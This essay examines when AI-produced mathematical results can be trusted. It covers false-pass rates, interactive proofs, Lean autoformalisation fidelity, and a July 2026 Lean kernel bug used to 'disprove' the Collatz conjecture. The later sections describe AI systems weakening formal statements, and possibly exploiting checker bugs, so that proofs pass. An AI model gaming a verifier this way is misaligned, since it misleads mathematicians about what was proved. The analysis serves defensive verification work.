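Suppose an editor wants to be 99 per cent sure that a claim is true once it passes a check, and the check passes 95 per cent of true claims. If 30 per cent of a source's claims are true, the check can pass at most about 0.4 per cent of the false ones. If only 0.1 per cent are true, it can pass at most about one in 100,000 of the false ones. An editor who wants to ignore where claims came from therefore needs a check strict enough for the worst generator that might submit something.

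### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky gave an informal version of the rule in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first, knowing only who they are, their listener Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 per cent likely and Charles's 10 per cent. After both present equally good technical arguments with references that check out, Barry has a minor advantage at best. Equal credentials, however, don't offset a difference in arguments. If David gives a detailed argument about physics and Ernie gives a poor one, Arthur still finds David's claim much more likely after learning that the two have the same credentials.

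Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by what causes what. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists, and someone who already has the whole argument doesn't need the hint. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs only at night, and only for some of the night. Learning that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely. But if you already know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night tells you nothing more about the pavement. In the same way,

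P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

This does not carry over directly to AI-generated claims. Yudkowsky's expert reacts to an argument that already exists, but a generator writes the argument and often chooses what to argue for. Its choice of claims affects how likely they are to be true, and its skill at producing output that passes the check affects the verdict. Knowing the verdict doesn't block either influence. Screening off follows from the direction of cause and effect for Arthur and the expert, whatever the probabilities are, but for a generator and a checker it depends on the probabilities, above all the false-pass rate.

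Yudkowsky adds that Arthur has to understand the technical arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". Even then, authority still matters a little, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counter-evidence, and because judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come from decades of experience. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. Stronger arguments can easily outweigh that difference, and he mentions finding a small algebraic error in one of Jaynes's books. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely present full technical cases to an audience able to follow them, and that the arguments they do present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly assess an argument still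 tend to give authority too much weight.

These limits hardly apply to a formal proof. The proof is the entire case for the theorem, and if it is valid there is no counter-evidence for an expert to know about. The limits apply in full to an experiment, where someone who knows the field may remember three failed attempts to get the same result. They also apply when a person reads an AI system's informal argument and finds it convincing. As a later commenter on the essay pointed out, one flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who only half follows it may well miss the flaw. Such a reader has a high false-pass rate, especially for the sources that write most persuasively.

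### One pass in a hundred tries

So far each claim has had one try at the check. An AI system can have many. Suppose it rewrites a flawed analysis over and over and submits each version to a referee. If a false claim passes with probability *f* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that it passes at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a check has a false-pass rate of 2 per cent, a false claim tried 100 times has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, chance of passing at least once. A true claim would almost certainly pass at least once too, so a pass somewhere in those 100 tries is very weak evidence that the claim is true. It would raise the claim's probability from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent, whereas a pass on a check run only once would have raised it to 95 per cent.

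The tries have to differ from one another. Running the same tests on the same program a hundred times normally gives the same result a hundred times. If the referee catches the same mistake in every version, 87 per cent is too high, and if the system learns from each rejection, it may be too low. A lower false-pass rate helps a great deal. At one in a million per try, a false claim has only about one chance in 10,000 of passing within 100 tries, so a claim that started at 0.1 per cent still reaches about 91 per cent. But with a million tries its chance of passing rises to about 63 per cent, and for an AI system a million tries may not be many. Only when the false-pass rate is exactly zero does the number of tries make no difference at all. (Researchers have a related problem when they test a large batch of different hypotheses and report the ones that pass.)

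In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky describes the general problem, which is the main exception to the rule about arguments and authority. A "clever arguer" who wants to sell you a box that may contain a diamond makes only true statements, each of them real evidence, but chooses which to make. With enough signs to choose from, the arguer could apparently make you believe anything.

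Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? That depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

- If the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them either way, the answer is 8/9, or about 89 per cent.
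- If the speaker always names three heads at random when there are at least three, it is about 59 per cent.
- If the speaker names every head and keeps quiet about tails, the other seven flips were tails, and it is about 6 per cent.

The words are the same and equally true each time, so a listener deciding what to conclude from them should take into account the speaker's rule for choosing what to report.

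The hundred tries work in the same way. Anyone who saw all the results could tell almost at once whether the claim was true, since a true claim would pass about 95 times and a false one about twice. Someone who hears only that the claim passed gets almost none of that information. What a speaker leaves out can also be evidence. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky says that the probability of a diamond should rise while the clever arguer is making points and then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because there are evidently no more to make. Similarly, if a company would have been glad to announce that its system succeeded on the first try, but announces only that it succeeded, a reader can infer that it probably took more than one try.

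None of this justifies rejecting evidence merely because someone selected it. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes. Companies surely choose which AI results to publicise, but if a sound kernel has accepted a proof, the theorem is true even if thousands of failed attempts went unreported.

### Checks that work against any source

An editor will rarely know the false-pass rate of a new generator, especially if its developers have trained it to pass. Computer scientists can avoid needing to know this rate by designing checks whose false-pass rate stays below a known limit for every possible source, including one designed to defeat the check with full knowledge of how it works.

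Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced such *interactive proofs* in the 1980s. A *prover* answers a *verifier*'s questions to try to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time and can make random choices, while the prover has unlimited computing power. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) defines an interactive proof by two properties. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier almost always accepts. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, the verifier almost always rejects, whatever prover it faces. This is weaker than the soundness of a kernel, which never accepts a false statement.

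Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test for matrix multiplication that limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer, whoever the prover is. Suppose somebody claims that the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square grids of numbers), *A* and *B*, is *C*. Redoing the multiplication by the usual method takes about *n*³ steps. The verifier instead picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only about *n*² steps. If *C* is correct, the two always agree. If *C* has a wrong entry in row *i* and column *j*, changing the *j*th digit of *r* from zero to one changes the difference between the two results in row *i*, so at most one of the two values can make that difference zero. The verifier therefore catches the error at least half the time, however intelligent the prover is, provided that the prover has to hand over *C* before seeing *r*.

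The verifier can improve on a success rate of one half by repeating the test with fresh random columns and accepting *C* only if it passes every time. If a false claim passes one round with probability at most *q*, it passes *T* rounds with probability at most *q*ᵀ, the bound given in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Twenty rounds of Freivalds's test bring the false-pass rate to just under one in a million. Repetition helps here because the claim has to pass every round, whereas it hurt in the case of the hundred tries because the flawed analysis had to pass only once. At a false-pass rate this low, the share of true claims hardly matters unless the source is almost always wrong, as the bottom row of the table shows.

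A limit on the chance of accepting a false claim can hold for every prover and still be too high to be useful. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks an AI-written conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, it passes 99.5 per cent of the time. Freivalds's test does better because each comparison combines all the entries in a row, so a single error shows up in at least half of the possible tests.

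Zhang and colleagues also contrast this kind of guarantee with an average error rate. When developers use one language model to judge another's answers, they usually measure the judge's accuracy over many tasks. Such judges agree well with people overall, but researchers have found that they favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A generator that learned to exploit those preferences could get far more false answers past the judge than the average suggests, so a 2 per cent false-pass rate can become 40 per cent. *Trust but Verify*, which has one language model question another, therefore doesn't claim formal soundness. It notes that a model near the limit of its competence may miss a flawed argument, and it treats the value of the model's verdicts as something to measure.

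Human checkers make mistakes too, and every extra round gives them another chance to reject a true claim. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a true claim in 5 per cent of rounds, it passes all twenty rounds only about 36 per cent of the time. That is a serious problem for whoever submitted it. It makes little difference to someone looking at a claim that has passed, as long as the reviewer's mistakes don't also let false claims through, because a true claim's 36 per cent chance of passing is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than a false claim's one in a million.

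Cryptographers also use a weaker guarantee that does depend on the prover's computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes *statistical soundness*, which holds even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, from *computational soundness*, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, roughly those whose running time grows manageably as problems get bigger. With computational soundness, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one should take far more computing power than anybody has. For example, a prover might commit to a long document by publishing a short fingerprint of it. Many documents share that fingerprint, and a prover with enough computing power to find another one could swap it in later.

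People accept the weaker guarantee because it makes checking take less work. Chen and colleagues study computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert or a database, and whose result stays the same if a few of the answers are wrong. When later questions can depend on earlier answers, their statistically sound protocol needs more rounds as the computation gets deeper, while their computationally sound protocol, which gives the weaker guarantee, needs a fixed number.

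A computationally sound check makes most facts about the source irrelevant, including whether the prover is honest and how often it has been right before. But its operators' computing power still matters, as does whether they know a faster way to forge proofs than everyone else does. If a false claim produced on an ordinary laptop has a one in a billion chance of passing, that figure doesn't apply to a claim from someone who has broken the underlying cryptography.

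### Does good espresso need a reliable machine?

Philosophers have long argued over the similar question of why knowledge is better than true belief. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge would. According to *reliabilism*, a person knows something if it is true and they believe it because of a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, objects that this cannot explain the extra value of knowledge. A true belief is no better for coming from a reliable source, just as a good espresso tastes no better for coming from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

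Zagzebski's swamping argument, which seems to support ignoring provenance, starts from a belief that is already true. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, imagines two identical cups of coffee, both clearly delicious, and sees no reason to prefer the one from the reliable machine. The drinker has in effect already checked the coffee. Before anyone has tasted either cup, the machine's reliability is an excellent reason to choose its coffee. The argument therefore applies to an AI-generated claim only after a check has established that the claim is true, and it doesn't help decide which checks are good enough to establish that.

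In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) defend reliabilism by arguing that a reliable source makes future true beliefs more likely. Suppose the way to Larissa has two forks, and a car's navigation system gives the right direction at the first. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second too, but if it was merely lucky, the driver may well get lost. Goldman and Olsson say that this advantage depends on four conditions that usually, though not always, hold: similar problems come up again, the same method is still available, people keep using a method that has worked, and a method that is reliable in one situation is reliable in similar ones.

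Pritchard objects that they attribute the value to the wrong thing. A reliable coffee machine is worth having because it will make more good coffee, but that adds no value to the coffee already in the cup. Olsson (2009, *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*) accepts that reliability doesn't make the belief itself more valuable. He holds that it does make the whole state of knowing more valuable, because that state includes having acquired the belief in a reliable way. He imagines a traveller whose local guide picks the right road at the first of three junctions by a lucky guess. The traveller would surely want to know it was a guess, even though the direction was correct.

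Pritchard and Olsson hardly disagree about whether to accept or reject a claim. Neither thinks a true belief becomes truer because its source was reliable. The friend's warning is a reason to find another guide, not to go back to the first junction. Someone who thinks provenance matters can therefore use Goldman and Olsson's reply to argue for recording which systems produced which results, but not to cast doubt on a result that a strict check has already established.

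Goldman and Olsson also suggest, as a psychological hypothesis, that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake because such processes usually lead to true beliefs, much as they come to value good motives in themselves because those usually lead to good actions. This might explain why some mathematicians would feel uneasy about a correct proof from a system with a very poor record, though their unease would not be evidence of a mistake in the proof.

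The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts Plato's answer to Socrates, which was that knowledge is tied down. A traveller with only a true belief about the route may give it up when the road seems to bend the wrong way, while one who knows the route keeps going. Besides a reliable origin, a strict check can also tie a belief down. An engineer who has seen a result pass such a check has good reason to keep relying on it, even after hearing something unflattering about the system that produced it.

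Suppose two AI systems each prove the same theorem, one on its first attempt and the other on its ten-thousandth, and a sound kernel accepts both proofs. Both proofs establish the theorem equally well. But if a mathematician next has a question whose answer nobody can check, the number of attempts is a good reason to ask the system that needed only one. This still depends on Goldman and Olsson's conditions that the new question must resemble the old one and that the developers must not have replaced the system with a new version in the meantime.

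## Does the thing that was checked say what was claimed?

When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, whoever wrote the proof. But readers usually want to know about a theorem stated in words, and somebody had to translate it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of how this can go wrong in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean, where ℕ stands for the natural numbers:

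∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

This mistake would do little harm, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon find the error. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose the writer correctly requires all three numbers to be positive, but accidentally adds a condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ, so *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ cannot equal *c*ⁿ. A schoolchild could prove this version, and the kernel would accept the proof. Checking a proof therefore catches translation errors that make the statement false, but not errors that leave it true and trivial.

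### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers, all written by an internal AI model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the original number of papers as 722. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives 719, the number left after the three withdrawals. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also broke. None of the three papers had been formalised.

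In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. The online repository carried a warning, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. The two figures may count different things, and OpenAI may have added code between them, but on either count most of the release had no formal proof.

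A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls that impressive in itself. He stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorem in these cases, and his impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still unfinished.

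These 38 cases are gaps in coverage that anyone can find by reading the formal statements. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the other statements match their papers. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a much smaller comparison, part of an AI-written website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six different kernels accepted all 26 files, but running more kernels would not have shown whether the pages described them accurately. AI agents compared the files with the pages and found that most of the descriptions matched, but thirteen overstated what the files prove. The agents listed another twenty problems to deal with later. In most of those, the file proves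 something about its own definition, while the page describes the real thing that the definition is meant to represent.

### A faulty proof of a true theorem

Translating mathematics into a formal language with AI is known as *autoformalisation*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that people use the word for two different tasks. In proof translation, someone has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI has to turn a written proof into a formal one. The AI succeeds if Lean accepts the result with no gaps and no added axioms. In text translation, the AI has to translate every definition, theorem and proof without changing its meaning. Lean can check whether a proof translation has succeeded, but not whether a text translation has kept the original meaning.

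Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a school-level theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked ChatGPT to put that argument into Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but the submitted argument is still wrong.

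They then examined a much harder case. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, and the two do not match. In one lemma, the written proof gives the bound

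‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

while the closest result in the Lean code amounts to

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here *F* is a smooth function, *N*⁻¹*F* is the solution of a differential equation with *F* on the right-hand side, and the subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it takes into account. *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. To bound a given number of derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses four more derivatives of *F* and the Lean code uses five more, so the Lean result is weaker. The numbers differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series. In a second example, a bound on a term involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a substantially different method, and nobody can recover the written inequality from the Lean one.

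Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The code's versions of these two estimates were enough for the formal proof. They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they conclude that it still needs the same refereeing as any other.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to use. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes exactly what the author claimed, and *argument-faithful* if it also uses the author's argument. A statement-faithful artefact is enough for a physicist who only wants to know whether solutions can break down. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper needs more, because no kernel has checked that bound. A journal that publishes the written proof also vouches for its argument.

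But Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they write that a correct formal proof is no evidence about whether the written one is correct. An AI system will usually find a formal proof more easily if it starts from a sound argument than from a broken one, so its success is some evidence for the argument. That evidence is weak if the AI could have proved the theorem without help, as ChatGPT obviously could with the cubic. If someone had first formalised the three papers that OpenAI withdrew, the sign error might have stopped the attempt and been discovered. But the AI might also have worked around the error without reporting it, producing correct Lean code while the mistake remained in the paper.

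### What the undecidability result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity a faithful translator faces. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if some natural number fits the definition of *n*.

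Suppose the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. For every *n* there is a solution, *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so no number fits the definition and *r* does not exist. Lean will still accept a translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes *n* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and the identity holds. The accepted theorem is therefore about the number 1, although the number in the author's remark does not exist.

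To translate such passages faithfully, an AI would have to work out whether *r* exists. With nine or more unknowns *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, no algorithm can do this for every polynomial. It would remain impossible even with a magic box that solved the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer that question in general. The box could be used to find out whether the equation has a solution for any particular *n*. But if there kept being solutions for one *n* after another, the translator would never know whether to give up.

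So no AI translator can handle every meaningful text correctly and also decline every text that refers to something that doesn't exist. The result does not show that any particular translation is wrong, or that nobody can check it. One line of reasoning was enough to check *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, although no method works for all programs. The theorem also allows a cautious translator that sometimes answers "undecided".

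It also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, which people can find by comparing the two versions. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed ChatGPT to the lemma and asked about discrepancies, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes. Their question was leading and covered only one lemma, and they say that checking such examples by hand is very slow, but the result suggests that AI could do much of the comparison.

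Eigner and colleagues argue that humans should stay involved because some sentences have two reasonable meanings, and only the person responsible for the claim can say which was intended. They also cite the undecidability result, but that is not a very good reason, because mathematicians have no general method for these problems either.

### When the same AI writes the statement and the proof

When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it typically submits an attempt, revises it after each rejection and stops when Lean accepts. These revisions can change the formal statement as well as the argument, unless someone else has set the statement in advance. A system rewarded only for getting code accepted has no incentive to keep a hard statement when an easier one would pass.

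Even if a system alters statements only occasionally, the altered ones can make up a large share of the results that pass. Suppose an AI system receives 100 hard claims and proves 20 of them as stated. For another 8, it proves a weakened formal statement. Lean then accepts 28 proofs, and 8 of them, or 29 per cent, do not establish what their papers claim. This share is much higher than the 8 per cent of claims the system altered because most of the unaltered claims failed. If another system proves the same 20 claims and never alters a statement, all its accepted proofs establish their claims. The kernel's false-pass rate for formal statements is zero in both cases, but the rate for the claims as people understand them depends on which system translated them, so provenance matters again.

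What was verified can differ from what was claimed even when the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. According to Meta's paper, the AI had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one that was accurate. Another, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked the translations for meaning, but mostly with other AI systems. These complaints are very serious, though they concern only one or two of the 26 books.

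For a kernel-checked proof, the reader mainly needs to know who wrote the formal statement and whether they settled it before the search for a proof began. If mathematicians wrote the statement in advance and nobody has changed it since, it doesn't matter which AI found the proof or what its developers rewarded it for.

### Freeze, translate back, change one thing

Eigner and colleagues turn these concerns into a procedure for checking AI-produced results. It has more stages than this, but these are the ones that deal most directly with fidelity:

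1. **Freeze the claim.** Before any checking starts, write down what has to be verified in the author's own words. This includes the objects involved, whether the claim is about all of them or only some, every condition, the exact conclusion, and anything the claim assumes to exist. If a phrase is ambiguous, list every reading. Nobody may then substitute an easier claim or add a condition without a human's approval.
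2. **Write each artefact from the frozen claim.** If several programs will check the claim, write the input for each one afresh. Translating one program's code into another's would copy any misreading.
3. **Translate the artefact back into words.** The back-translation has to be literal, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", so that someone can compare it with the frozen claim.
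4. **Change one condition or number and rerun the check.** If the check still passes when that item ought to matter, the artefact was not using it.
5. **Give a verdict on fidelity.** The artefact may match the claim, prove it by a different argument, or establish something else. The auditor can also report that fidelity is undecided, or that a faithful attempt at a proof failed.

The rerun would expose the version of Fermat's Last Theorem with the stray condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Changing "*n* is 3 or more" to "*n* is 2 or more" makes the real theorem false, since 3² + 4² = 5². The faulty version can still be proved by the same argument, so something must be wrong with it. A failed rerun is less informative, because changing a number can break a formal proof for trivial reasons.

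For many of OpenAI's results, other mathematicians fixed the wording of the claim long ago. Lech's conjecture, for example, predates the systems involved, so a reader can compare its wording in the earlier literature with the Lean code. On the procedure's scale, the code for that paper would count as establishing something other than what was claimed. The Navier–Stokes theorem would count as proved by a different argument, at least in the places that Bastounis and colleagues examined.

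Eigner and colleagues tried the checking stage on two small claims, using Lean and two other mathematical programs. One claim was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. Before running anything, the system listed two readings of the claim, that the maximum is exactly 0.37 or that it rounds to 0.37. Lean refuted the first and proved the second. No program can determine which reading the author meant. If the system had been free to choose a reading after seeing the results, it could have reported that the claim was true.

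The example illustrates the procedure but is not evidence that it works. Eigner and colleagues did not run the fidelity audit on the example, and they have not measured how often the procedure catches a mismatch. In their implementation, one AI writes the artefacts, the back-translations and the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way every time. A back-translation can also be wrong. If the AI wrote "prime" where the author wrote "odd", it might translate "prime" back as "odd", and the comparison would show no difference. Eigner and colleagues suggest having a different model or a human repeat the audit on a sample.

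They also hold that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of fidelity. That seems too strict, because two systems that tend to make different mistakes are unlikely to misread a claim in the same way. Given Meta's experience, though, such agreement deserves little weight until someone has tested how many planted errors the systems catch.

### Statements in Mathlib and statements on new foundations

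Comparing a claim with its formal statement takes far less work if the statement uses definitions that experts have already reviewed. The kernel checks the formal proof, however long it is, but someone has to understand the statement and every definition it relies on. Statements vary enormously in how many new definitions they need.

| Formal statement | What it needs beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| A new result on the zeros of the zeta function, from OpenAI's release | Nine lines, using Mathlib's own definition of the function |
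| The Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of essential definitions, within more than 250,000 lines of imported code |

OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues think a nine-line statement built on Mathlib's definition of the function leaves little room for rigging. (Mathlib also already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a stronger claim about the same zeros, when AI proved it in November 2026.) A reader still has to go through the nine lines. For example, the paper makes the same claim for a wider family called Dirichlet *L*-functions, which a formal statement about only the zeta function would not cover. A mathematician who knows Lean can check that in minutes.

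The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. According to the theorem, each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called *sporadic* groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. Buzzard explains that the theorem is stated in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code, because Mathlib still lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions in Tau Ceti.

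Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument has some merit, even though it sounds circular. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong and described some other group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof.

However, an accepted proof shows only that the list leaves nothing out, not that everything on it belongs there. If someone had defined one entry so loosely that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept it. Nobody has suggested that Tau Ceti contains such a mistake, and TauCetiProject's review tool instructs AI models to look for incorrect formalisations and statements that are only vacuously true. But these reviewers are AI models too, so their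 approval should count only as much as their record of catching such errors justifies.

Human experts could read the 5,600 lines of definitions, which would be a lot of work, though the definitions are only a tiny fraction of the library. They could also use Lean to prove well-known facts about each sporadic group as defined in Tau Ceti, such as that it is simple and has the number of elements given in the standard tables. A badly wrong definition would be unlikely to pass both tests. Once the definitions have passed, it no longer matters that an AI wrote them.

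## Could the source have fooled the checker?

A correct formal statement doesn't help if the checker accepts a bad proof of it. In July 2026 someone used a bug in Lean's kernel to make Lean accept a refutation of a famous conjecture.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number by repeating one step. The step is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

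On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance and with no visible gaps, that the conjecture is false. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the official kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of *nanoda*, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour later. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same derivation could just as easily have been used to "prove" the Collatz conjecture.

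The bug was in how the kernel handled definitions of new data types, which can have parameters that the rest of the definition never uses. In one complicated kind of definition, the kernel dropped the unused parameters without checking the expressions supplied for them. Someone could therefore supply a malformed expression and derive a contradiction from it.

This bug alone would not have gotten the proof past nanoda, which did check that position. But the older version of nanoda had an unrelated bug: when an expression picked out one component of a data structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The Collatz proof put such an expression in the position that the official kernel did not check, so a single malformed expression got past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version that would have rejected the proof was available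 before Kumar published.

A mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident. Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, catches the malformed expression. The Collatz proof bypassed the front end through *metaprogramming*, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura thinks that would be misguided. Someone with a dishonest proof could bypass the front end in other ways, such as writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to be able to reject bad definitions on its own.

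### Had anyone asked the AI to cheat?

The evidence points to a person who set out to exploit the flaw, rather than an AI that cheated because it couldn't settle the Collatz conjecture. The official release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), credits Kumar with discovering the bug and with demonstrating that one proof could exploit both it and a bug in nanoda. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company, whose product uses Candle, a rival proof checker he helped to write. Neither account establishes exactly what he told the AI to do or how much of the work it did. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

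Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. In a discussion among Lean users in December 2025, Jason Rute (2025) described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare so far. He was also thinking of cruder tricks, such as placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem so that anything can be proved.

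This is reassuring about the AI systems people have used so far, but less so about future ones. A system that developers reward for every accepted proof could learn an exploit without intending to deceive anyone. Max, who co-wrote the LessWrong post, expects this to happen because this kind of training has regularly produced models that cheat. He wonders whether some of the kernel bugs that OpenAI reported in 2026 were found that way, but he offers no evidence.

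### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

Suppose a kernel accepts one in a billion of the faulty proofs that people write by accident. If people write a million such proofs, the chance that the kernel accepts any of them is about one in a thousand. Mathematicians could use it for decades without trouble and reasonably conclude that it was safe.

But someone looking for a flaw can read the kernel's source code, work out which unusual definitions it mishandles, and write one on purpose. A single flaw is enough, and it works every time until someone fixes it. The false-pass rate for that source is then close to 100 per cent, even though the kernel hasn't changed. A long record with honest users is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will perform against a source that can search for its weaknesses.

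Until 2026, few people had the skill and patience for such a search. AI has made it much easier, and Breitner describes a short spike of bugs that summer in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Three days before the Collatz proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to look for more kernel bugs, and the developers made six more fixes.

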